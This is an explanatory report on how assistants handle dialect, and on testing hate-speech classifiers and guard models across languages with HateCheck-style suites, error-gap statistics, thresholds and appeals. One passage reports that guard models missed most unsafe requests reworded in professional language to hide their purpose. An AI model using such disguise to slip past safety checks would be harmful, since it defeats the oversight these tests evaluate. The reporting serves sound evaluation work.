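It is not obvious that an assistant should reply in African American English when a user writes in it. A reply in standard English can feel like a correction, and speakers of a dialect may reasonably ask why software should adapt to everyone's tone except theirs. But an assistant that replies in dialect may guess the user's background wrongly or produce a caricature of how the user's community talks.

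OpenAI's 2025 rules favoured matching a user's mood but not their identity. When a user opened with a drawn-out "yo", OpenAI wanted an equally casual greeting. In voice conversations, the model was not to put on a Nepalese accent just because a user asked about Mount Everest. If the user asked for the accent, the model was to change only its pronunciation, without adding "my friend" or a remark about brave sherpas. If a user on video in traditional dress asked for dinner recipes, the model was not to suggest dishes from the culture it inferred from the clothes. Assuming that a user who uses African American English grammar wants replies in African American English involves a similar inference.

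The few studies that asked speakers give some support to this caution. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), Jeffrey Basoah and colleagues had 498 AAE speakers and 487 speakers of queer slang answer questions with suggestions from an assistant. The assistant used either standard American English or the participants' own variety. Both groups relied more on the assistant that used standard English. AAE speakers also trusted it more and preferred it. Speakers of queer slang showed no such preference, and the assistant that used their slang gave them a stronger sense of talking to someone.

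In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), Eve Fleisig and colleagues asked native speakers of ten varieties of English to judge replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the models imitated the style of a message in a less prestigious variety, the replies were especially prone to stereotyping. GPT-4's imitations were warmer than GPT-3.5's but contained more stereotypes. Both models are now old. The speakers may have been objecting to bad imitations rather than to the idea of a reply in their own dialect, so they might accept one from a newer model that imitates the dialect better.

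We can't learn much about other languages from either study. Many Arabic speakers write to friends in their regional dialect and rarely use Modern Standard Arabic in conversation, so a reply in Modern Standard Arabic could seem odder to them than a standard English reply does to an AAE speaker. A developer would have to ask Egyptians and Moroccans separately.

Until there is better evidence, an assistant should reply by default in a plain, relaxed form of the standard language, and switch to a dialect when the user asks. When editing, it should keep the dialect the user has already chosen. If someone asks for help with the rhythm of a verse in AAE, for example, "correcting" the grammar would damage the verse.

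### The same request from Montevideo and Manchester

Suppose two users each ask, in Spanish, for a short birthday message to post publicly for a friend everyone calls Negrito. One has mentioned living in Montevideo, the other in Manchester.

| | User in Montevideo | User in Manchester |
|---|---|---|
| What to infer | The word is a nickname, and most readers will take it as one | The word is a nickname, but some readers may translate it literally |
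| What to ask | Nothing | Nothing before writing |
| What to write | The message, with the nickname | The same message, a sentence about how English readers may take the word, and a version with the friend's first name |
| What to leave alone | The friend's race and the user's | The friend's race and the user's |

The assistant should fulfil both requests, because the user is plainly fond of the friend. In Manchester, it should also include the note, since a similar post led to Cavani's fine and suspension. The note should be short and leave the choice to the user.

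OpenAI's 2025 rules handled a political slogan in much the same way. When a user who had said they were in the United States asked whether all lives matter, the model was to say yes and add that opponents of the Black Lives Matter movement had used the phrase. When someone asked in Korean, with no sign of an American context, the model was to say yes without the note. The reply to a Spanish request for the birthday message likewise needs no warning when nothing indicates where the readers are.

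It makes sense for an assistant to ask a question when the answer would change the wording. If the user in Manchester wanted the message in English, the assistant could ask whether to keep the nickname in Spanish, but it should not translate it literally unless told to. It should not question users about their motives to decide whether to help. OpenAI's 2025 rules on illicit requests forbade that, and someone writing a birthday message would find it insulting.

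The assistant also has to be careful with what it knows about the user. Mowshowitz reports that the new Model Spec tells models to draw on a user's history without overgeneralising from it or revealing private information. A user who lived in Manchester last year may have moved, and most of their followers may be in Uruguay. The assistant should therefore give more weight to what the user says about the readers in the request than to an old conversation.

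If the user had not supplied the nickname "negrito", the assistant should have used the friend's name or "amigo", even for a user in Montevideo, because it would not have known whether this friend liked the word.

The 2025 Model Spec let adaptation to a local market override only its weakest defaults, except to comply with the law. If a developer classed "negrito" as a slur everywhere, Uruguayan usage could not make the message acceptable. The developer therefore has to decide whether this use of the word is a slur before applying a ban with no local exceptions.

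## Reporting both errors for every language and dialect

If most of a test is in English, a supplier can truthfully call its system 95 per cent accurate even if it fails most Arabic speakers. Anyone choosing or running a system therefore needs both error rates for every language and dialect its users write in. Public test sets make a first check easy, but comparing the results fairly takes some care.

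### HateCheck and its contrast cases

A functional test checks how a system handles one kind of sentence, so it can expose weaknesses that testing on posts held back from the training data would miss. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote the 29 English tests in *HateCheck* after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests cover forms of hate, such as threats, and the other eleven contain harmless contrast cases. One test includes "I hate immigrants" and another includes "I love immigrants", so a classifier that reacts only to the word "immigrants" will get one of them wrong.

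The researchers wrote most of the sentences as templates and filled the gap with each of seven groups. Five annotators labelled each sentence. The researchers then dropped any template if fewer than four annotators gave the intended label to any one of its sentences, which left 3,728 sentences. The lead author, who is not a native English speaker, wrote most of them, and two colleagues checked them. Seven of the ten annotators were white, two were Middle Eastern and one had a mixed background, so we can infer little from their near-unanimous agreement about how Black readers would judge the sentences with the n-word.

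The four systems tested in 2020 and early 2021 got between 18.5 and 39.5 per cent of the 81 harmless sentences containing reclaimed slurs right. SiftNinja, a commercial filter, scored lowest, passing all 15 sentences with the b-word and flagging the other 66. Overall, it rarely flagged anything and missed 91 per cent of the hateful sentences, so it did much better on sentences that quote hate to condemn it, getting 79.8 per cent right compared with 15.6 per cent for Perspective.

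### How current models score

Newer models do far better on the same sentences. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran HateCheck on four language models from Chinese companies in September 2026. All four scored above 0.95 for balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of hateful and harmless sentences that a system gets right. Progress has been uneven, though. A year earlier, *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reported that Llama 3 misjudged 71 per cent of the reclaimed slurs.

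The high averages also hid a gap between groups. HateCheck puts different group names into the same templates, so Wang and Song could compare a model's errors on sentences about women with its errors on the same sentences about six other groups. Hy4 Preview missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. Hy4's output described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

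Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt did not close the gap, although the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. It also raised Hy4's extra misses for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition doesn't mention immigration status.

Reclaimed slurs also still cause errors. The model GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 13 harmless sentences about Black people, eight of which used the reclaimed form of the n-word. HateCheck has only 19 sentences with that reclaimed form, so the model got about four in ten of them wrong despite an overall score of 0.965. Chance and Chang's audit of reclaimed slurs found that real posts are even harder to judge.

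HateCheck has been public since 2020, so some models may have been trained on its sentences. Röttger and colleagues warned from the start that a good score shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness.

### Ten more languages

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. For each language, one native speaker with experience of hate speech research adapted the English sentences instead of translating them literally. The targeted groups vary by country, and those in the Hindi set include lower-caste people. Three native speakers labelled each of the 36,582 sentences.

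The researchers used the suite to test a classifier they had trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts. It recognised 94.3 per cent of the hateful Arabic sentences that contained swear words, compared with 79.3 per cent of the Polish ones. But it correctly allowed only 10.3 per cent of the Arabic sentences that quoted hate to condemn it, compared with 61.4 per cent of the Polish ones. Reporting only one of these comparisons would mislead readers about which language the classifier handled better.

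Multilingual HateCheck leaves out reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the ten languages have no direct equivalents of the English examples. A platform therefore can't use it to find out whether a system would delete the Greek drag queen's podcast or the Turkish video from Berlin. The test also covers only one variety of each language. The Arabic is Egyptian and the Spanish is Argentinian, so a good result is weak evidence of how a system handles Moroccan Arabic or the Spanish of Madrid.

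### The eight-part protocol

Sabadin and colleagues propose an eight-part protocol that treats the difference between the best-served and worst-served communities as a main result. They use "variety" for any language or dialect that a tester reports separately.

1. Native speakers from the community write the test cases or check them. Machine translation alone is not enough, because it tests how a system handles translated text. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) also warns that badly translated prompts can distort comparisons between languages.

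2. Each harmful case has a harmless counterpart with wording as similar as possible, such as the same request from a parent and from a stranger.

3. The tester reports the false-positive rate and the miss rate for every variety, with the number of cases and a margin of error. The report also gives a measure of how well the system ranks harmful cases above harmless ones, and compares it with the accuracy of native speakers.

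4. The headline figure for each kind of error is the gap between the best and worst varieties at a stated threshold, next to the gap that chance alone would produce.

5. Harmful cases without slurs or other marked words form a category of their own, so a system can't pass by recognising vocabulary.

6. The test includes mixed languages and unusual scripts wherever people write that way. For Hindi, *HateCheckHIn* (2022) offers six tests of this sort, and every model its creators tried did very poorly on them.

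7. The tester states who labelled the cases, how those people relate to the community, and how they settled disagreements.

8. Developers never train on the test cases, and testers replace them regularly because the words that carry abuse change.

The fourth part needs the most care, since a system could reduce the gap by getting worse in its best language. A buyer should therefore also look at the error rates for the language or dialect the system handles worst.

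### Five systems in eleven languages

To try out the protocol, Sabadin and colleagues ran five openly available systems on HateCheck and Multilingual HateCheck. The first was the word list made from HurtLex, the translated collection of insults. The second was a multilingual toxicity classifier with a threshold of 0.5. The other three were guard models: Qwen3Guard in two sizes, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, and PolyGuard, with 7 billion.

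The harmless sentences mention groups, condemn hate, deny a hateful statement or swear without malice. The English set also includes reclaimed slurs and innocent words that look like slurs. The hateful sentences all imply contempt without using slurs, swear words or open insults. Each cell below shows the percentage of harmless sentences flagged, then the percentage of hateful ones missed.

| Language | HurtLex list | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
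|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7 / 60.7 | 51.8 / 42.1 | 41.3 / 15.0 | 26.2 / 8.6 | 60.7 / 0.7 |
| Mandarin | 41.5 / 54.3 | 61.8 / 18.6 | 40.0 / 27.9 | 23.0 / 24.3 | 61.2 / 5.7 |
| Spanish | 36.5 / 62.9 | 55.7 / 29.3 | 48.9 / 19.3 | 30.5 / 9.3 | 63.5 / 4.3 |
| Italian | 32.5 / 75.0 | 46.5 / 38.6 | 49.0 / 24.3 | 26.1 / 11.4 | 59.1 / 1.4 |
| Dutch | 30.8 / 67.1 | 39.1 / 37.1 | 45.7 / 25.7 | 25.1 / 10.0 | 58.9 / 2.1 |
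| German | 30.6 / 83.4 | 51.8 / 40.0 | 49.9 / 33.1 | 31.0 / 15.9 | 65.4 / 5.5 |
| Portuguese | 29.0 / 75.4 | 57.8 / 24.6 | 43.8 / 28.3 | 25.6 / 12.3 | 63.6 / 3.6 |
| French | 21.1 / 73.6 | 41.9 / 54.3 | 42.0 / 25.0 | 30.3 / 12.1 | 63.0 / 5.0 |
| Polish | 13.6 / 85.0 | 40.7 / 45.7 | 43.5 / 42.1 | 31.1 / 18.6 | 63.9 / 2.9 |
| Arabic | 4.3 / 100.0 | 43.9 / 51.7 | 43.4 / 49.7 | 28.7 / 63.4 | 69.0 / 15.9 |
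| Hindi, Latin script | 0.0 / 100.0 | 57.7 / 18.6 | 22.7 / 72.1 | 19.9 / 77.1 | 56.7 / 40.0 |

No system kept both rates below 20 per cent in any language. These sentences are deliberately difficult, so the rates don't predict how many ordinary posts each system would get wrong.

The word list raised the most false alarms in the languages where it matched the most words, and missed the most hate where it matched few. It caught some implied hate in English, but largely because the sentences contained words such as "gay" and "black", which also caused many of its false alarms.

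The classifier's errors depended heavily on how high its scores tended to be in each language. Its typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 57.8 per cent of the harmless sentences in Portuguese and missed 54.3 per cent of the hateful ones in French.

PolyGuard missed very few harmful sentences in most languages, but it flagged more than half of the harmless ones in every language. Qwen3Guard's results depend on how an operator treats its middle verdict, "controversial". The table counts only "unsafe" as a flag. If "controversial" counted too, the small version would flag 68 per cent of the harmless sentences in Hindi and 78 to 85 per cent in every other language.

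### Why romanised Hindi can look well treated

If a buyer compares only how often each system flags harmless text, Hindi appears to be the language treated most fairly. It has the lowest rate of any language for the word list and all three guard models. The larger Qwen3Guard flagged 19.9 per cent of harmless Hindi sentences, compared with 26.2 per cent in English.

The miss rates support the opposite conclusion. The same model missed 77.1 per cent of the hateful Hindi sentences and only 8.6 per cent of the English ones. It raised few false alarms in Hindi because it flagged few Hindi sentences of any kind. The word list is the extreme case, because it matched nothing in Latin letters and so had no false alarms and no detections.

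Many people write Hindi in Roman letters online, so the failure matters in practice. But the test has no Hindi in Devanagari, so we can't tell how much of the problem comes from the script. The toxicity classifier missed only 18.6 per cent of the hateful sentences, which Sabadin and colleagues take as evidence that software can in principle read romanised Hindi. The evidence is limited, because the classifier also flagged 57.7 per cent of the harmless sentences.

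### Comparison with native speakers

An error rate depends on the threshold, so Sabadin and colleagues also measured AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a system scores a randomly chosen hateful sentence above a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

For comparison, the first column of figures shows the balanced accuracy of the native speakers who labelled the sentences when the two suites were built. For yes-or-no judgments, balanced accuracy equals the AUC. The word list also gives only yes or no, so its figures are balanced accuracy too.

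| Language | Native speakers | PolyGuard | Qwen3Guard 8B | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Toxicity classifier | HurtLex list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Italian | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Polish | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Spanish | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Portuguese | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
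| Hindi, Latin script | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| German | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Dutch | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Arabic | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Mandarin | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Across eleven languages, the five systems did reliably worse than native speakers in 51 of the 55 pairs of system and language. PolyGuard in Dutch came close enough to the native speakers that the difference could be due to chance. The other three exceptions are the guard models in French, where the native speakers labelled 55 per cent of the harmless sentences hateful. Sabadin and colleagues regard the French sentences as contested. Röttger and colleagues had attributed most disagreement in their suite to annotators who failed to follow the guidelines. On either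 explanation, the French result is poor evidence that the guard models classify sentences as well as people do.

The two larger guard models did much better than the small one in nine languages, with an average AUC of 0.81 compared with 0.65. They were only slightly better in Arabic, where both reached 0.59 and the small model 0.55, and no better in romanised Hindi. PolyGuard's training data included both languages, so training on a language doesn't guarantee good results in it.

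A buyer who looked only at the average would see a clear improvement and miss that the gap between languages had grown. It's less certain that size caused the pattern, because only the two Qwen3Guard models come from the same family and nobody has repeated the comparison with the much stronger general models now available.

### Limits of the comparison

The researchers have ties to Tuteliq, which develops software to detect harmful behaviour in conversations, so they have an interest in showing that systems built around vocabulary fail. They tested no Tuteliq product, and they released their code and the result for every sentence so others can check the figures.

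Sabadin and colleagues' results show that five systems separate harmful from harmless sentences poorly. But they did not test their claim that judging behaviour works better across languages, and a system built around behaviour might do no better than those five. The test therefore does not support the company's approach over others.

The sentences are short and templated. None of the eleven languages has very little training data, and results could be worse for languages that do. The harmless and hateful sentences are also not matched pairs, so a low AUC may partly reflect harmless sentences that look more hateful than subtle hate does, such as one that quotes a vicious insult to condemn it.

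The guard models were also judging statements from a hate speech test, although their developers built them to judge requests to an assistant. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested these models on requests and replies in 13 language settings, using rules drawn from regional AI regulations. On the simplest requests, PolyGuard again flagged more readily than the larger Qwen3Guard. It missed 33 per cent of the unsafe requests and flagged 22 per cent of the safe ones, while Qwen3Guard missed 56 per cent and flagged 6 per cent.

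On requests phrased in professional language to hide their purpose, the two guard models' false-positive rates fell to 0 and 2 per cent, but their miss rates rose to 96 and 79 per cent. Neither model received the regional rules, so some of those misses reflect a difference in policy. In presenting these results, Zhao and colleagues sensibly highlighted a low false-positive rate only if the model also caught at least half of the unsafe text.

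### How large a gap chance produces

Even if a system serves every variety equally well, its test results will probably differ between varieties by chance. Suppose its true error rate is 10 per cent in each of ten varieties, and a tester uses 100 cases for each. One variety might have 6 errors and another 15. On average, the gap between the best and worst results will be 9.2 percentage points.

This figure comes from simulations, but a standard approximation gives the same answer:

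expected gap ≈ d × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the true error rate, n is the number of cases per variety, and d depends on how many varieties the tester compares. For ten varieties, d is about 3.08. If p is 0.1 and n is 100, the square root is √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100), or 0.03, so the gap is about 3.08 × 0.03, or 0.092. Because of the square root, halving the gap takes four times as many cases.

The table shows the gap, in percentage points, that Sabadin and colleagues found in simulations where the true error rate was 10 per cent everywhere.

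| Varieties compared | 50 cases each | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

A supplier that tests more languages will tend to report a larger gap, even if its system is just as fair as a rival's.

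Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem in many common measures of unfairness. In one real dataset, the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant after correcting for it. They propose a corrected measure of how much performance varies across all groups, which testers can use instead of the gap between the best and worst groups.

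Researchers usually estimate the margin of error for such a figure by repeatedly resampling the results and measuring how much the figure changes. This method fails for the gap between the best and worst rates, because those rates almost always differ in a sample, so the range never includes zero. In simulations with a true gap of 10 points, ranges that should have contained it 95 per cent of the time did so only 64 to 76 per cent of the time.

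### The permutation test

A permutation test avoids this problem by measuring how large a gap would arise if language made no difference. For miss rates, it works as follows.

1. Calculate the miss rate for each language and the gap between the highest and the lowest.

2. Put the results for all the languages into one pool, recording only whether the system caught or missed each case.

3. Shuffle the pool and deal the results back out at random, giving each language as many as it had before.

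4. Calculate the gap again, using the shuffled results.

5. Repeat the third and fourth steps several thousand times. The average of these gaps is the one to expect if the system serves every language equally.

6. Count how often a shuffled gap was at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value. If it is very small, chance is a poor explanation for the real gap.

When several cases come from one template, the tester has to shuffle them as a block. A system that misses "I'd rather die than date" followed by one group's name will often miss it with the other six, so the seven sentences aren't independent evidence.

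The results for the larger Qwen3Guard show why the test is useful. The model flagged 31.1 per cent of the harmless sentences in Polish and 19.9 per cent in Hindi, a gap of 11.2 points. The gap expected by chance was 11.6 points, and about half of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large as the real one, so these figures don't show that the model over-flags Polish more than other languages. For missed hate, the gap between Hindi and English was about 69 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance, and fewer than one shuffle in a thousand matched it. Without Hindi, there was still a gap of about 55 points, between Arabic and English.

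A small p-value doesn't identify the cause. The sentences in the eleven languages are not translations of each other, so the Arabic writer may have written harder ones. But native speakers scored about the same in Arabic (0.86) and Mandarin (0.85), while the larger Qwen3Guard scored 0.59 and 0.80, so harder sentences are unlikely to explain much of the model's lower score in Arabic.

### How many cases to test

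With about 200 cases per variety, a tester has an 80 per cent chance of detecting that one variety has an error rate of 20 per cent when the others have 10. To have the same chance of detecting a rate of 15 per cent, the tester needs about 800 cases per variety. Harmless and harmful cases each require these numbers, so a test of ten varieties needs about 4,000 cases to detect a 10-point gap in either error rate, and about 16,000 to detect a 5-point gap. If three native speakers label each case, the smaller test requires about 12,000 judgments.

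We also assumed an error rate of about 10 per cent and independent cases. Testing a system that flags 30 per cent of harmless sentences takes roughly twice as many cases, by our estimate, because its results vary more. Sentences built from the same template are not independent. Multilingual HateCheck has about 140 sentences of implied hate per language, but they come from about 20 templates. This made the gap expected by chance 1.7 times as large as it would have been with independent sentences, so the 140 carry about as much information as 50 unrelated ones. Writing new templates would improve the test more than inserting more groups into the old ones.

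### What to ask a supplier for

A buyer can start by running the public test suites, which takes little time and will expose a system that can't handle a language at all. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, since the developer may have trained on the suites. The buyer should then commission a private test set from native speakers of each language and dialect its users write in. The set should include dialects such as African American English and the reclaimed terms that Multilingual HateCheck leaves out.

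For each variety, the supplier should report both error rates, the number of cases and templates behind them, the AUC and the threshold. If it serves Hindi speakers, it should report results for Hindi in Devanagari and in Latin letters separately. Neither an overall average nor a list of supported languages can replace these figures. Qwen3Guard's developers report coverage of 119 languages, but the larger version performed close to chance in romanised Hindi.

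The buyer should also ask who labelled the test. Some suppliers use a language model as the judge, which is cheap but may repeat the mistakes of the system being tested. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a joint test of safeguards in several languages, the testers used the human verdict whenever people and the model judge disagreed. They concluded that subtle harms still need human review.

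Individual buyers may have too little influence to get these figures. Sabadin and colleagues want regulators to make large platforms report performance by language in the risk assessments they must already carry out under the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. This would most help users of languages in which a platform has few paying customers and little commercial reason to test.

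## Setting thresholds, human review and appeals

Once a platform knows a system's error rates, it still has to decide which scores lead to action, what that action is and how users can challenge it. These decisions depend heavily on how rare abuse is, because when nearly all posts are harmless, even a low false-positive rate produces many mistakes.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose people write 1,000,000 posts in a month, and 5,000 of them are abusive. A classifier catches 90 per cent of the abusive posts, or 4,500. Its false-positive rate is 2 per cent, so it also flags 19,900 of the 995,000 harmless posts. Only 18 per cent of its 24,400 flags are right.

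Now suppose a million posts in a dialect contain as much abuse and the classifier catches the same share of it, but its false-positive rate is 4 per cent. It flags 39,800 harmless posts, and only 10 per cent of its flags are right. If the platform deleted everything the classifier flagged, someone who wrote 50 harmless posts a month in the dialect would lose two of them on average, while other users who wrote as many would lose one.

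Abuse can be rarer than this. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports Meta's estimate that bullying and harassment made up 0.07 to 0.08 per cent of what appeared on Facebook in early 2025. At that rate, a million posts would include about 750 abusive ones, and only about 3 per cent of the classifier's flags would be right.

### Moving the threshold

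The table continues the example with other invented thresholds. It assumes that the false-positive rate in the dialect is always twice as high.

| Threshold | Abusive posts caught (of 5,000) | Harmless posts flagged (of 995,000) | Flags that are right | Flags that are right in the dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,750 | 49,750 | 9% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 4,500 | 19,900 | 18% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 3,500 | 4,975 | 41% | 26% |
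| 0.9 | 2,500 | 995 | 72% | 56% |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 spares 14,925 harmless posts but misses another 1,000 abusive ones, or about 15 spared for each one missed. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 spares only about four for each one missed. A platform that considers leaving up one abusive post as bad as deleting five harmless ones should therefore choose 0.8. For threats of violence, it might consider one missed post as bad as 20 wrong deletions, and then it should stay at 0.7. This is a reason to set a separate threshold for each kind of abuse.

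For posts in the dialect, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 prevents about eight wrong deletions for each extra abusive post missed. A platform that considers one missed abusive post as bad as five wrong deletions should therefore choose 0.9 for the dialect, although 0.8 is better for the standard variety.

### One threshold or several

Platforms should set a threshold for each language, using posts that its speakers have labelled, because the same score can mean different things in different languages. The toxicity classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested gave harmless sentences far higher scores in Portuguese than in French, so no single threshold would suit both. A single threshold is easy to explain and doesn't require the platform to guess what variety a post is in. However, software can usually tell which language a post is in, and it can send the posts it can't identify, such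 as many that mix languages, to a person.

Setting a threshold for a dialect is harder. Suppose a threshold of 0.75 would cut the dialect's false-positive rate to 2 per cent, but the classifier would then catch only 80 per cent of the abuse. Harmless posts in the dialect would be flagged no more often than other harmless posts, but the platform would miss 1,000 abusive posts instead of 500, and many of their targets would probably be speakers of the dialect.

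The platform would also have to recognise the dialect. Suppose 5 per cent of a million posts are in it, and a program correctly classifies 90 per cent of dialect posts and 90 per cent of the rest. The program would find 45,000 of the 50,000 dialect posts but mislabel 95,000 others as dialect, so about two-thirds of the posts that got the lenient threshold would not be in the dialect. Abusers could add a few dialect spellings to get the lenient threshold. For African American English (AAE), guessing the dialect comes close to guessing the writer's race, which raises the same privacy objections as inferring sexuality from a profile.

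Nobody appears to have published a test of separate thresholds for dialects on a working platform. Until someone does, the safer choice is one threshold per language, set so that the false-positive rate is tolerable in the dialect the system handles worst. In the example, a platform willing to delete 0.2 per cent of harmless posts would remove posts automatically only above a threshold of 0.9.

Communities can also choose their own settings. Discourse, which makes forum software, offers a tool based on language models that each forum can adapt to its own norms. A forum for drag performers could allow friendly insults without anyone having to guess who its members are. But the forum's settings don't help those members when they comment on a newspaper's page.

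### Human review, reduced reach and warnings

A platform can use two thresholds by attaching a milder action to the lower one. In the example, it could remove posts above 0.9 automatically and send those between 0.7 and 0.9 to reviewers. The reviewers would read 20,905 posts a month, which would take about 174 hours at 30 seconds each. If they judged 95 per cent of the posts correctly, the platform would remove 4,400 of the 5,000 abusive posts and wrongly remove about 1,940 harmless ones. Deleting everything above 0.7 would catch only 100 more abusive posts but wrongly remove a total of 19,900 harmless ones.

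The benefit depends on reviewers understanding the posts. They would receive 37,810 harmless posts written in the dialect. If they didn't know the dialect and misread one in five as harmful, they would wrongly remove about 7,560.

Even a reviewer who knows the language may have to apply a bad rule, as when a moderator upheld the removal of the "tugeges" comment. In the Oversight Board's *The Most Important Thing* (2026), Angela Minayo of the free-expression group Article 19 asks platforms not to make removal the first step, and suggests sending some political speech to a human reviewer or pausing to consult people who know the context. Rachel Olpengs, who coordinates a Kenyan coalition on moderation, accepts that platforms need automation but expects more words to change meaning during the coming election campaign.

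Reducing a post's reach, which means leaving it up but showing it to fewer people, can slow the spread of abuse until someone reviews it. But the writer may never find out, and so cannot appeal. If nine in ten flags on posts in a dialect are wrong, a platform that quietly demoted every flagged post would wrongly limit the reach of that dialect's speakers, and removal counts would not show it. The platform should therefore tell the writer and lift the restriction after a fixed period unless a reviewer confirms it.

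A warning before posting leaves the decision to the writer. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Matthew Katsaros, Kathy Yang and Lauren Fratamico describe a randomised experiment in which Twitter prompted people to reconsider tweets that seemed harmful. Those who saw the prompts posted 6 per cent fewer offensive tweets than a control group. Twitter reported that people cancelled 9 per cent of the replies that triggered a prompt and revised 22 per cent, but only 37 per cent of the revisions were less offensive. By those figures, about 17 in every 100 prompts led to a cancelled or milder reply, and 69 led to no change.

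That is a modest benefit, but the measure takes little effort, and a mistaken warning harms the writer much less than a mistaken removal. Some of the cancelled replies may have been harmless, though. If speakers of a dialect see the prompts twice as often as other people, they could also come to believe that their ordinary speech is unwelcome. A platform should measure how often harmless posts in each dialect trigger a warning, and how often their writers then decide not to post.

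The Oversight Board recommended warnings of this kind in the "tugeges" case. Meta had already introduced one after an earlier case. Meta's *Notifying Users Before Posting Potential Violations* (2025) describes that case, in which Meta removed a comment from a Russian protest discussion because it called someone a "cowardly bot". In its February 2026 reply to the Board, Meta said it had fully implemented the new recommendation. It cited a short course that erases a user's first strike, and Instagram notices that tell people someone has reported their comment as hurtful and let them delete it.

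More than 80 per cent of those who started the course finished it, but both measures apply only after the person has posted. The course also does little for someone whose post was harmless, since they have to study a rule they didn't break to clear the strike.

### Meta's shift towards user reports

In January 2025, Meta began relying more on user reports and treating hateful conduct as a less severe violation, though it kept the option of removing posts automatically. Kenya did not fall under the exception for countries in crisis, because Meta had not declared a crisis there for the African Union election. Meta's software still searched for listed slurs in Swahili markets because of political tension. The company plans to continue these searches until the 2027 general election and then decide whether to stop.

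Checking only the posts that users report can make removals much more accurate. Suppose users report 10,000 of the million posts in the example, and 2,000 of those are abusive. If the classifier keeps the same error rates, it flags 1,800 of the abusive posts and 160 of the harmless ones, so 92 per cent of its flags are right. But it catches only 36 per cent of all the abuse, because nobody reported the other 3,000 abusive posts.

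Campaigners disagreed about the change. The EFF, an American digital rights group, thought less automated flagging and more staff for appeals were good ideas in theory, but condemned Meta for loosening its hate speech rules at the same time. Based on the announcement, the Center for Countering Digital Hate warned in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that enforcement could stop in 97 per cent of key policy areas.

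The published figures don't settle the matter. The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent at the end of 2024 to 0.07–0.08 per cent in early 2025. Meta attributed the rise to a spike in March, and its bullying and harassment rules are separate from its hate speech rules. SMEX (2025), another digital rights group, argues that Meta's figures probably don't reflect what is on its platforms, because the new policy also changed how Meta assesses and reports violations. If Meta stops prohibiting an insult, the measured amount of hate speech can fall even if users see just as much of it.

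The Board asked Meta to study how the changes affected refugees and asylum seekers. In June 2025, Meta said only that it was assessing whether such a study was feasible, and that it had considered user reports as a safeguard before making the changes. User reports are a weak safeguard against coded abuse, which may go unreported.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company was beginning to use more advanced AI to enforce its rules, and was also using AI to measure how much prohibited content remained. If both systems fail to recognise the same slur, the abuse will stay up and the published figures will not include it.

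### Appeals and published accuracy

The Oversight Board has asked Meta for several changes that would help people whose harmless posts contain a slur. The table combines the Board's account from June 2026 with what Meta reported in March 2026.

| Recommendation | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Let users say in an appeal that an exception applies | Partly done. Users can add context, but the Board doesn't know in which languages |
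| Give those appeals priority for human review | Meta is still assessing feasibility |
| Publish accuracy by language or region | Meta has launched a new set of measurements but had shared no results by June |
| Show reviewers every image in a carousel | Meta is still assessing feasibility |

The recommendations on appeals date from 2021. In May 2026, 73 of the Board's recommendations were still in progress, some of them since 2023.

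A writer's explanation may reach a reviewer too late to matter unless it is given priority. Meta says it ranks content for human review by how severe it is, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. A comment calling a friend "my cholo" would rank low on severity and speed of spread, although its writer could explain what it meant in a sentence.

According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), about 91 per cent of its enforcement on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram was correct at the end of June 2026. These global averages can hide serious failures. If 5 per cent of removals were in a language where only 60 per cent were correct, the overall figure would still be 91 per cent as long as about 93 per cent of the other removals were correct. The averages also leave out the abuse that Meta missed.

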